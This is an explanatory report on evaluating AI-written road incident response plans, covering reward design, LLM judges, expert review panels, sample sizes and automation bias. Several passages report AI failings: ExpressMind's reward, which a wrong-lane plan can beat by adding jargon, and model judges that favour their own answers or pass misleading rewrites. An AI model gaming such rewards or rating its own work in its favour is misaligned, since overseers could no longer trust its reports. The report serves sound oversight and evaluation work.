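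Counting actions would not work either, because road crews work in parallel. A second ambulance adds no time at this crash, but someone elsewhere may need it. The agency would have to predict time in minutes and add a penalty for every unit in use. The definition also covers only actions that change nothing. Reopening a lane with people in it can make matters much worse, and the formal rules should remove that action before the look-ahead begins.

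An agency would then have to measure the model's prediction errors on its own closed incidents. Dispatch logs record what crews did and when, but not what would have happened if the tow truck had left ten minutes earlier. The look-ahead is therefore better for comparing different orders of the same necessary steps, such as towing the car before or after the cleanup, than for deciding whether to send an ambulance.

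## Language models as judges of plans

A formal check covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, and a traffic simulator can't assess a rescue. A second language model can read the whole plan and comment on anything in it. It answers in seconds at any hour, so a control room could use it to check every draft.

The judge's prompt contains a scoring guide, the incident record and the plan. For the crash on the northbound freeway, the guide might define safety scores from 1 to 6, or it might be a single question, such as whether the plan sends an ambulance for the injured driver. The judge returns a score or a verdict, and a program can hold back any plan that scores too low or fails. The verifier in *Virtual Traffic Police*, which passes or fails changes to traffic signals, is such a judge. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of emergency triage tools, used a more careful version.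 It gave GPT-5.2 the same guide that clinicians used, ran it seven times on each case and kept the median score. Taking the median removes occasional odd scores but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### ExpressMind

In *ExpressMind*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes response plans for Chinese expressways. They first trained it on traffic laws, policy documents and questions about road operation. They then used 1,786 records of real incidents in Shandong province, each arranged in four stages: a description of the incident, its causes, the response and an evaluation of the response.

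In this second phase, the model wrote 16 candidate plans for an incident and a program gave each one a reward. Training then made the model more likely to write plans like those that beat the group's average. The reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

- **Structure:** the number of stage headings present, from 0 to 4, multiplied by 1 if they are in the right order and by 0 if they are not.
- **Vocabulary:** the share of each stage's text that consists of expert terms, such as "upstream interception," averaged over the stages, minus a penalty for unnatural text. The terms come from more than 500 emergency plans and from national standards.
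- **Similarity:** the cosine similarity in meaning between the plan's analysis and response stages and the closest of five reference answers from similar past cases.

Suppose a crash blocks lane 1 and the plan closes lane 2. Wang and colleagues don't give the weights, so this example sets them all to 1. It also assumes that each stage has 60 words, six of them expert terms, and that the wrong lane number lowers the similarity from 0.90 to 0.89.

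| Part of the reward | Right lane | Wrong lane | Wrong lane, three more expert terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| Vocabulary | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| Similarity | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Total | 5.000 | 4.990 | 5.003 |

Naming the wrong lane lowers the score by 0.01 points, while leaving out the last heading would lower it by a full point. Three extra expert terms in the response stage would make the wrong plan score higher than the right one. The mistake might also raise the plan's similarity to the five past cases, because one of them may have involved closing lane 2.

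If the 16 candidates were otherwise identical, the 0.01 difference in reward would still matter, because training compares them with each other. But candidates usually differ in wording too, which can easily change the reward by more than 0.01. The model may still copy most lane numbers correctly because it learned from real records, but the rewards do little to encourage this.

A model judge then scored the finished plans on five qualities: safety compliance, preventive insight, logical consistency, actionability and depth of cause analysis. ExpressMind scored 8 to 9 out of 10 for safety compliance and actionability, higher than general models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Without the reward training, it scored lowest of all.

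Part of this improvement was to be expected, because training had directly rewarded two things the judge scores. "Preventive insight", despite its name, measures whether the plan completes the four stages, and the score for cause analysis depends partly on professional terminology. None of the five definitions requires the judge to compare the lane or location with the incident record. Safety compliance covers safe distances, protection of the scene and evacuation, and a plan for the wrong lane can include all of these.

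Wang and colleagues don't name the judge that scored the plans or compare its scores with human ones. For short exam questions, they used GPT-4o with a stricter scoring guide. GPT-4o had to compare exact figures, emergency numbers and the order of steps with a reference answer, and deduct heavily for safety errors. A judge using that guide would be more likely to catch a wrong lane, but it needs a reference answer, and none exists during a live incident.

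According to Wang and colleagues, ExpressMind is deployed in Shandong's expressway management system, and a version that also interprets video is used in Shandong and Zhejiang. When this version detects an incident, it saves ten seconds of video, analyzes the scene and produces a response plan. Wang and colleagues call this a fully autonomous pipeline from perception to decision. In their tests, accuracy and recall were above 90 percent for six types of incident, so some plans will still be based on a misinterpretation of the scene.

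The paper doesn't describe any check of a plan against the facts, or any approval by a person, before crews act on it. Operators may well do both, since the paper also calls the output "handling recommendations." But the paper gives no figures on how many plans operators used, changed or rejected, or on how the incidents turned out. Like the reports that Li and colleagues reviewed, it doesn't document sustained routine operation.

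### What a high score means

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A framework integrating large language models and vector knowledge bases*, used GPT-4 Turbo to score 100 generated emergency plans and ten official ones for completeness, consistency, relevance, clarity and style. These were standing plans for ten kinds of emergency, such as earthquakes and accidents with dangerous goods. The generated plans averaged 92.23 out of 100 and the official ones 96.20. The paper reports the ratio of these averages, 95.87 percent, as the generated plans' similarity to human-written ones.

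The figure therefore compares the plans' scores rather than their texts. By this measure, an earthquake plan and a food shortage plan would be 100 percent similar if both scored 92. The result also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the average scores were 79.99 and 88.66, which gives a similarity of 90.22 percent.

GPT-4 Turbo may have scored the plans more on form than on content. In a sample with five plans for each kind of emergency, six of the ten kinds, ranging from animal disease to accidents at sea, had the same average score, 92.32, and the same variance. Completeness, which meant having all the expected parts, made up 41 percent of the total score, and none of the five criteria directly covered whether an instruction was correct. Qin and colleagues say that people must review the generated plans before use.

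CIEval is a set of 4,820 questions about 26 types of crisis. One asks how rescuers at a vehicle fire on an expressway should deal with the automatic locks of damaged cars. *A benchmark for evaluating crisis information generation capabilities in LLMs* (Han, An and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4's scores with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 80 items. The correlation between human and machine scores was 0.397 on one measure and 0.514 on another, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship.

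Han and colleagues considered this good enough to replace manual scoring with GPT-4. But if the first figure is an ordinary Kendall correlation without ties, GPT-4 and the students would rank about 30 percent of pairs of answers in opposite orders, compared with 50 percent by chance. The students had experience with crisis information, but firefighters or dispatchers might have scored the answers differently.

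Agreement can be much higher when the guide breaks the task into specific points. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to computer attacks, scores each response at fixed checkpoints. The correlation between its three judges and a security expert was 0.96, and 98 percent of the scores differed by at most one point. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), judges answered yes-or-no questions about research plans. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.937. However, all the judges wrongly answered "yes" more often than they wrongly answered "no." For a response plan, a wrong "yes" could mean giving credit for an ambulance that the plan doesn't send.

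Experts were less satisfied with the judge in the test of dangerous-goods rules. Thomas and colleagues asked two experts to review 100 scores from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One accepted 74 of the scores and the other accepted 71.

### When the writer checks its own plan

The model that wrote a plan can also review it, which saves setting up a second one. Shim and Wei (2026), in *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, tested a system of this kind on route planning. GPT-4 Turbo had to plan tours that visited every city exactly once and returned to the starting point, some spread over several days. A verification module checked each tour against the rules. If a tour broke a rule, the module identified the rule and prompted the model to try again.

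The module raised the share of valid solutions from 85.63 to 95.38 percent over 800 runs, reducing the number of invalid solutions from 115 to 37. Self-checking accounts for only part of this improvement, because the model checked its own work only for new types of problem. For familiar types, the system tested the rules as mathematical conditions. Shim and Wei don't report separate results for the new types. With more than 15 to 20 cities, the module still detected broken rules, but the model could no longer reliably correct them.

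The rules for these tours are also unusually clear. Anyone can check whether a tour visits a city twice, but a response plan may need an ambulance for reasons that no rule covers.

A language model checks its own plan more thoroughly if the prompt sets out the steps of the check. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) uses a prompt that has the model check the plan action by action, as the formal checker did with the plan for the diesel leak. But the model can still make a mistake at any step, for example by treating the lane as empty while the maintenance crew is still in it.

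Models are also worse at correcting their own text than someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often a model fails to correct an error in its own output that it corrects when the error comes from an outside source. This rate was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5 percent for fourteen open models, and an 89.3 percent reduction in this rate from adding the word "Wait."

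A control room could therefore start a new conversation and present the plan as another person's draft. This takes almost no effort and should avoid much of the blind spot. It won't help with knowledge the model lacks, because a model that has learned the wrong isolation distance for chlorine will probably accept it in anyone's plan.

### Tests with planted errors

The most direct way to test a judge is to plant a known error and check whether the judge detects it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did this with records of AI systems carrying out tasks in patient files. Six open models each judged 193 correct records and 416 copies with one error each, and they judged every record separately.

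When the judge models had only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct records and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. With the full record, including the data from the patient files, they flagged 6 percent of the correct records and 84 percent of the faulty ones. A model that judges plans in a control room therefore needs the incident log as well as the plan.

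Several of the planted errors have close equivalents on the road:

| Planted error | Road equivalent | Found by a majority of judges | Found by a rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Wrong incident | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug or test | Wrong UN number | 100% | 0% |
| Required check skipped | Lane reopened without looking | 95% | 100% |
| Action reported but not taken | Ambulance "sent" but never requested | 90% | 100% |
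| Test result ignored | No ambulance despite a reported injury | 85% | 100% |
| Value misreported | Wrong lane copied from the log | 35% | 70% |

The judges did worst on misreported values, the error most similar to naming the wrong lane in a response plan. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that passed a record with this error, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the value contradicted the patient's file. A control room should therefore treat any contradiction that a judge mentions as an objection, whatever the overall verdict. It should also withhold the writer's reasoning from the judge, because including it lowered the detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points.

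Specialized training did not make the judges more reliable. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Combining the six judges was only slightly better than using the best one. Combining their majority verdict with the rule-based program raised detection from 87 to 97 percent, because the two methods missed different errors.

Ghafouri's judges could compare an action with a record. Omissions are harder to detect because they leave nothing in the text to compare. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the correct note higher in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the range fell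 to 50 to 63 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not make the judges usable.

Changing the task helped somewhat. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts from the conversation and then check whether each one was in the note. This method found 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single prompt that asked for both steps, run with more computation, found 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. According to the companion study, *One note in three* (2026), this prompt found 58.9 percent of the critical omissions. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. These results suggest asking a model that checks a response plan "Does the plan send an ambulance?" instead of "Is anything missing?"

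Judges can also miss a change in certainty. In *FACTWASH* (2026), a judge passed 14 of 20 misleading rewrites, of the kind that turn hearsay into fact, because the central claim was still there. The reference plan contains an error of this kind, where the possible blanket in the California log became an animal.

### Fluent plans and familiar ones

A language model can score a well-written plan higher than it deserves. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports that judges give fluent text high scores despite factual errors, treat clear organization as completeness and treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. Length can also raise scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. A short entry such as "Ambulance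 requested, arrival not confirmed" could therefore score lower than a confident paragraph about an ambulance that nobody has called.

Ansari and colleagues studied whether language models favor their own work when judging. Eight models from four companies each answered 620 medical questions, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. All eight favored their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other models did.

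Language models can favor their own answers even when the judging criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if the answer was their own. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. On medical questions, the most affected criteria included those about emergency referrals, which are similar to the decision to send an ambulance.

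The size of the bias is disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured preference to the judges' uncertainty about difficult cases. *SecRespond* found little sign of judges favoring models from their own family. The errors that models share are still reason enough to choose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the plan.

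### Objection or approval

The figures from Fox and colleagues show why a judge's objection is more informative than its approval. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 plans omit something important, and the judge performs as their fact-by-fact method did on medical notes. It would flag about 25 of the 100 incomplete plans and 24 of the 900 complete ones. An objection would raise the chance of an omission from 10 percent to about 50 percent, which easily justifies a second look. But 75 of the 951 plans that passed would be incomplete, so a pass would lower the chance only from 10 to 7.9 percent.

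A pass is stronger evidence that a plan is free of other kinds of error. Ghafouri's best judges found well over 80 percent of the planted errors with few false alarms, but these were single errors in short records, and a few types were much harder to detect. If errors are rare, most warnings will be false. Ghafouri calculates that 25 percent of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1 percent of records were faulty, and 63 percent if 5 percent were. Operators who get three false warnings for every real one may start to ignore all warnings.

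Operators can therefore trust a model judge to raise an objection but not to approve a plan. Each objection should quote the log entry or rule it is based on, so that the operator can settle it in seconds, and a program should check that the quote is real. Requiring quotes is realistic, since the judge in *FACTWASH* quoted its source for 89 of 90 items without being told to. If the judge finds nothing, the screen should show "no objection" rather than "approved," and the plan still has to go through the other checks.

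## Expert review before a system is put into use

A model judge can't approve a plan, but the people who would have to carry out the plans can assess a large set of them before an agency starts using the system. They have time to look things up, discuss the plans and change their minds, as they would when reviewing a standing plan.

### Who reviews, and which incidents

The panel needs someone from every service that would receive instructions: a highway patrol officer, a fire officer, a paramedic, a tow operator, a control room operator and a member of a road maintenance crew. Agencies could easily forget the tow operator, although tow operators were the largest group of responders killed by drivers in 2023. Plans for leaking tankers also need a hazardous materials specialist. Each expert should read the whole plan, because an instruction to one crew can endanger another.

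*Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's guide to writing and reviewing emergency plans, suggests bringing in reviewers from outside the jurisdiction, who find it easier to challenge assumptions. It also advises leaders to explain the purpose of such a review beforehand, so that planners don't take it as fault-finding.

The panel should review two groups of incidents. The first is a random sample of the agency's closed incidents, which shows how the system handles ordinary work, mostly breakdowns and minor crashes. Such a sample will often miss a particular kind of severe incident. If one incident in 500 involves a leaking tanker, a random sample of 150 has a 74 percent chance of including none. The agency therefore has to add a second group of rare and severe incidents, such as a tanker leak, a battery fire in a tunnel or a crash with many injured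 people. It should report the results for the two groups separately, because a combined average would not show how well the system handles either kind of incident.

### Five criteria for a plan

FEMA's planning guide lists five criteria for judging plans written by people: adequacy, feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance. The definitions below come from version 3.0, published in 2021. *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2025) appears to be a newer edition, so an agency should check the wording in its current copy. FEMA wrote the criteria for standing plans, but they also work for a single incident.

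The corrected plan for the crash with the torn diesel tank is a good example. It passes the formal check because the lane now reopens only after the cleanup, but an expert panel could still find a good deal wrong with it:

| Criterion | What reviewers ask | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Does the plan identify the essential tasks and rest on valid assumptions? | It assumes that the injured driver can wait eight minutes while the fire crew stops the leak. |
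| Feasibility | Can the services do this in time with the resources they have? | Only if a maintenance crew can arrive by minute 30. |
| Acceptability | Does it suit the incident, the commander's intent, the cost and time limits, and the law? | One closed lane is proportionate, but the fire officer may want a second one for protection. |
| Completeness | Does it include every task, the order, the times and the desired end state? | Nobody warns approaching drivers or removes the truck. |
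| Compliance | Does it follow official guidance? | Caltrans sends a hazardous materials team to a leak, but this plan doesn't. |

According to FEMA, a feasibility test should be rigorous and standardized, while acceptability is largely a matter of judgment. A reviewer can therefore answer the question about the maintenance crew with dispatch records, but needs a fire officer's opinion on the second lane.

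Yes-or-no questions make the criteria easier to apply. ReadyCommunity's *Evaluating the Plan* (2023), a one-page handout for community planners, asks whether the organizations involved can accomplish their tasks and whether supplies will be in the right place when needed. A road agency could ask the same questions about each crew and vehicle in a generated plan.

### A separate mark for danger

The first question on the rating form should be whether any instruction or omission in the plan could injure someone. A reviewer who answers "yes" copies out the instruction or names the missing action. The agency counts these answers separately from all other scores, because the average score can be high even when one plan is lethal. If nine plans score 10 out of 10 and a tenth, which would kill someone, scores 1, the average is 9.1.

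Medical researchers already have experts mark hazardous advice separately from scoring its quality. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, three ear, nose and throat consultants reviewed advice from three models and from the treating doctors, presented in random order. They scored qualities such as medical adequacy and conciseness from 1 to 6, and marked whether the advice was hazardous for patients.

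A reviewer should also record how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. The three physicians in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* did this for advice on helping patients breathe. They considered harm highly likely in only one of the 11 cases with errors, but thought it could be severe or fatal in two. A single harm score would have combined these two judgments. A missing warning sign on the road may rarely cause a crash, but such a crash could kill several people.

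Reviewers' criticisms of lesser faults are easier to count when they choose from a fixed list of reasons. Raters in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, a study of 45 answers about emergency care, could choose from reasons such as factual errors or too much detail. Developers of a system that writes road incident plans could use similar counts to decide whether to correct lane numbers or shorten the plans first.

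### What an average of nine conceals

Chen, Tao and colleagues built E-KELL, an early Chinese system, to answer questions about leaks of hazardous chemicals (*Enhancing Emergency Decision-making with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, 2023). The people it was meant to help gave it excellent scores. E-KELL uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked statements, for example that handling liquid ammonia requires cold-resistant clothing. A language model extracted the statements from Chinese regulations and standards, and volunteers with expertise in chemical leaks then corrected them, leaving 2,264 statements.

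When someone asks a question, E-KELL retrieves the most relevant part of the graph and guides a small language model, ChatGLM-6B, through it step by step. For a question about protective clothing, the steps go from the type of hazard zone to the protection level, and then to the required equipment.

The researchers put ten questions to E-KELL, to ChatGLM-6B without the graph and to GPT-3.5, which produced 30 answers. Fourteen firefighters and five emergency commanders scored a random selection of them from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written them. The researchers also checked each answer against the standards themselves:

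| | E-KELL | ChatGLM-6B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 9.06 | 8.57 | 8.78 |
| Accuracy | 9.09 | 8.54 | 8.82 |
| Conciseness | 9.03 | 8.80 | 8.62 |
| Instructiveness | 9.09 | 8.69 | 8.84 |
| Answers that complied with standards | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

(The paper's summary gives 9.09 for E-KELL's instructiveness, but its results table gives 9.06.)

ChatGLM-6B scored 8.54 for accuracy, although six of its ten answers departed from a standard or regulation. One of the six left out checking the wind direction before isolating a leak, which Chen and colleagues say could have had severe consequences. A system whose ten answers all complied scored about half a point higher. An agency that required an average accuracy score of 8.5 would have accepted all three systems.

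Even the perfect result in the last row is doubtful. E-KELL's answer about a leak of sulfur dioxide and propylene correctly describes sulfur dioxide as non-flammable, but then describes it as the greater explosion risk. Propylene is highly flammable, so a crew that believed this answer could take precautions against the wrong gas. The researchers still counted all ten of E-KELL's answers as factually correct. They also praised GPT-3.5 for warning, incorrectly, that propylene reacts with water and makes a fire worse. An expert review therefore needs someone to look up the facts as well as collect opinions.

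Newer studies can still report very high averages. In *What Will Happen Next* (2026), 20 experts scored generated accounts of how emergencies could develop. The average was 4.4 out of 5, and 4.8 for accounts involving autonomous driving. These scores are encouraging, but an agency also needs to know about the worst plan in the set.

### Blind comparison with human plans

A review needs to include plans written by people for comparison, because those contain errors too. Goecks and Waytowich (2023) made an early comparison of this kind using DisasterResponseGPT, which gives a language model FEMA planning guidance and asks it for three possible plans. The user picks one and refines it in conversation.

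The researchers tested the system on one fictional incident, in which an earthquake sets off a landslide that destroys houses and blocks the main road into a Californian city. They then compared one human plan with the final plans from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, without outside raters. They concluded that the generated plans were comparable in quality to the human plan and that GPT-3.5's was the most similar to it. Both of those plans included sending a team to look for survivors beyond the blockage.

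GPT-3.5's plan lists clearing the road before stabilizing the slope above it, and gives both tasks to the same excavation crew. Goecks and Waytowich interpret such double assignments as tasks done one after the other. If so, the crew would be digging below a hill that could still collapse. GPT-4's plan assigns search dogs both to find survivors and to clear the road. The human plan has a weakness too, because it sends a rescue team into the city by an alternative route that the scenario doesn't mention. Comparing plans with a human one is therefore a poor substitute for judging each plan on its own.

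In a fairer test for road plans, an experienced operator would write a plan from the same early report the model received. Someone would put both plans into the same layout, and expert reviewers would rate them in random order without knowing who or what wrote them. Knowing the source can affect the scores. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026), a study from Hong Kong, some experts became more skeptical once they knew that a text was AI-generated, and often gave lower scores. Asking the reviewers at the end to guess the source of each plan would show whether they could tell which one the model wrote.

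*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind comparison in which hospital doctors submitted 25 real treatment questions and received four answers to each, three from AI systems and one from a human researcher. All the answers had a similar layout, length and style. The median overall score was 4 out of 5 for both the AI and the human answers, but the human answers did significantly better on reliability, clarity and new information. The doctors' satisfaction with an answer didn't correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature it cited, so a reviewer may be satisfied with an answer without having checked its sources.

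A road agency should standardize the layout of the plans without changing their content. It shouldn't make them all the same length, because excessive length is a fault in a plan used in a control room.

Recent expert evaluations in closely related work are less favorable than E-KELL's. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 75 questions each, based on Korean police manuals. Police experts and language models scored the 225 answers and a set of reference answers taken from the manuals. The reference answers averaged 3.88 out of 5, and the models averaged between 2.69 and 3.06. The models scored lowest on emergency calls (2.37) and traffic (2.55), although the test had only three questions on emergency calls and four on traffic.

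The models scored slightly lower than the manuals on harmlessness (3.80 to 4.10, compared with 4.11) but much lower on factual accuracy (2.60 to 2.98, compared with 4.15). An answer can seem harmless because it is polite and cautious, even if following it would lead to an unlawful arrest. A road agency should therefore consider what would happen if a crew carried out the plan exactly as written.

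### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about a plan. In the diesel example, a paramedic may want to reach the injured driver at once, while a fire officer may insist on stopping the leak first. Both could have good reasons, and averaging their scores would hide that they still need to agree on which to do first.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of plans on which two reviewers give the same answer, but it can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers mark the same 100 plans as safe or dangerous. Both mark 90 as safe and two as dangerous. They disagree on the remaining eight, with each reviewer marking four as dangerous that the other marks as safe. They agree on 92 percent of the plans, but on only two of the ten that at least one of them marks as dangerous.

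Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.92, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer marks 6 percent of the plans as dangerous, so pₑ is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

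Researchers often measure reviewers' agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the plans rather than between the reviewers. In the Hong Kong study, experts rated answers from five model setups to open questions about the fire safety code. The researchers dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the experts disagreed strongly about them. Even on the remaining 68, the correlation was only about 0.54.

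A road agency that dropped disputed questions would lose the incidents it most needs to discuss, though dropping them may make sense when ranking models. Some disputes come from unclear rules. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* points out that even the Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. If the panel can't agree on whether a fire engine should block a second lane, the agency may need to clarify its manual before it can judge any plan, whether a person or a model wrote it.

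Reviewers tend to agree more on narrow questions. When two researchers in the hospital study independently judged whether cited sources were relevant, their kappa was 0.91. Reviewers should therefore answer "Does the plan close the lane the car is in?" more consistently than "How safe is this plan from 1 to 10?"

Experts may also reject plans that follow the rules. In the breathing support study, 95 percent of the model's recommendations followed the guidelines, but the physicians agreed with only 65 percent. They found important information missing in six of the 20 cases. So a reviewer who objects to a compliant plan may have noticed something the manual doesn't cover.

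Reviewers should first rate each plan alone, so that a senior officer doesn't sway the others, and then discuss where their ratings differ. If one reviewer marks a plan as dangerous, the majority shouldn't be able to dismiss that rating without explaining why, because the paramedic may be the only reviewer who can recognize a medical error.

### How many plans are enough

As with missed ambulances, if experts review n plans and find none dangerous, the system's true rate of dangerous plans could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the chance of finding no dangerous plan among n is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5 percent.

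If the panel reviews 150 plans and finds no dangerous ones, the rate of dangerous plans could still be as high as about 2 percent. In a control room that handles 50 incidents a day, that could mean one dangerous plan every day. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, or one dangerous plan every 20 days, the panel would have to review about 3,000 plans and find no dangerous ones. If it found one, it would have to review about 4,700.

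For E-KELL, even if all ten answers did comply with the standards, the true rate of non-compliant answers could be as high as 26 percent.

The calculation assumes that the plans cover a random sample of the incidents the system will handle. Fifteen plans for each of ten crashes don't count as 150 independent plans, because the model may make the same mistake every time it gets the same report. Severe incidents that were chosen deliberately don't count toward the overall rate and need a separate limit. For example, if none of the plans for 30 tanker leaks is dangerous, the rate of dangerous plans for tanker leaks could still be nearly 10 percent.

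If three experts each spent ten minutes on every plan, reviewing 3,000 plans would take 1,500 hours in total, or most of a working year for one person. Programs can check some points on far more plans, such as whether every plan for an injury crash includes an ambulance. The experts can then concentrate on errors that a program can't recognize. But if they review only 150 plans, the agency should not claim that such errors occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of plans.

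### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers can miss errors too, especially late in a long session. An agency can measure how often they do by planting errors, as researchers have done with model judges. The agency takes plans that experts have already approved, introduces one serious error into each, and mixes them in with the other plans under review. One altered plan might close the left lane instead of the right, another leave out the ambulance, and a third set a 100-meter cordon around a large chlorine spill instead of a 600-meter one.

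If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, they have caught 70 percent. If they are equally good at finding real errors and find none in 150 plans, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.9 percent, or 3/(150 × 0.7), instead of 2 percent. The number of clean plans needed to show a rate below 0.1 percent rises from about 3,000 to about 4,300. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent.

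The results are more useful if the agency breaks them down by type of error. Reviewers may find nearly every wrong lane but overlook half the missing ambulances, in which case they need a checklist more than extra time. The agency should also count how often reviewers mark an approved plan as dangerous, since a reviewer who objected to every plan would find all the planted errors.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because people tend to invent obvious mistakes. Errors from earlier versions of the system make better test material. The reviewers should know that the set contains some altered plans, but not which ones. The agency must remove those plans afterward so that nobody uses them as examples.

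### Trying the plans in an exercise

A reader at a desk may understand an instruction that a crew would misunderstand over the radio. FEMA recommends using training, exercises and real incidents to find out whether a plan's decisions, actions and timing lead to a successful response. The first exercise can take place around a table, with the control room operator reading out the generated instructions and each service saying what it would do and when. For example, on hearing "Close the lane beside the truck", the patrol officer and the fire officer may point to different lanes on the map.

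A later exercise can use real vehicles on a closed road. The organizers might change the incident report halfway through, for example by announcing that the car is electric, and check whether the new instructions reach every crew. They can also leave the tow truck out of one plan to see who notices. A safety officer should be ready to stop the exercise, because a bad instruction could lead to an injury even on a closed road.

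Exercises can reveal faults in how people use the plans, such as a screen that hides the second page, but each exercise covers only one or two incidents, too few to establish an error rate. FEMA advises turning the findings into corrective actions and making someone responsible for each one. Operators have far less time to check a plan than a panel that spends ten minutes on each one, so how they check plans is a separate matter.

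### When to review again

A new model version needs a new review, even if its developer describes it as a minor update. The 2 percent limit from 150 clean plans applies only to the version that wrote them. Newer models aren't always better at a particular task. In the test on Chinese highway images, the newer of two Gemini models did worse on most measures.

The agency can begin by running the new version on the old incidents and comparing the plans. This is a quick way to find out whether the new version has started to leave out ambulances. But the developers may have adjusted the system to do well on those incidents, so the experts also need a sample of incidents that the developers haven't seen. The same applies after the developers correct an error found in a review.

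A change to the prompt, the manual the system consults or the software that reads dispatch logs can alter the plans as much as a new model can, so it also needs a new review. A smaller review may be enough if the change affects only one kind of incident. For example, after a new edition of the hazardous materials guidebook, the panel could concentrate on plans for incidents involving dangerous cargo.

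FEMA lists other occasions for reviewing an emergency plan, including a major incident, a major exercise, a new law, and a change in equipment or personnel. Most of these are also occasions for reviewing a system that writes plans. For example, if a county loses one of its two ambulances, plans that were feasible last month may no longer be feasible.

Some companies update the models they host without giving every update a new name, so a road agency needs a contract that fixes the version. It should also record which version wrote each plan. Wu and colleagues warn that manual review can't keep up with the rapid release of new models. But an agency doesn't have to adopt every release, and it can keep using the version its experts have reviewed until they finish reviewing the next one.

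## Approving a plan while the incident is under way

A panel of experts can spend ten minutes on a plan, but an operator handling a live crash may have a minute or less. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, a 300-word plan takes 75 seconds just to read once. The operator may also be talking on the radio or dealing with a second incident. There isn't time to repeat all the earlier checks, but the operator can settle two or three points that need a person if programs have already run the other checks and the screen shows which points are left.

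The main danger is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. An operator may follow a mistake in the draft and close the wrong lane, or may fail to send an ambulance because the draft doesn't mention one.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Most of the relevant experiments come from medicine, and none of those described here tested the approval of a road response plan. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the clearest figures, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

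| Readers | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong. The readers first saw a run of correct suggestions, which put them in a similar position to an operator whose system has worked well for months. But an agency can't apply the percentages directly to its own staff, because the suggestions were simulated and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong.

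Other studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Language models can mislead doctors too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model's diagnostic advice was wrong.

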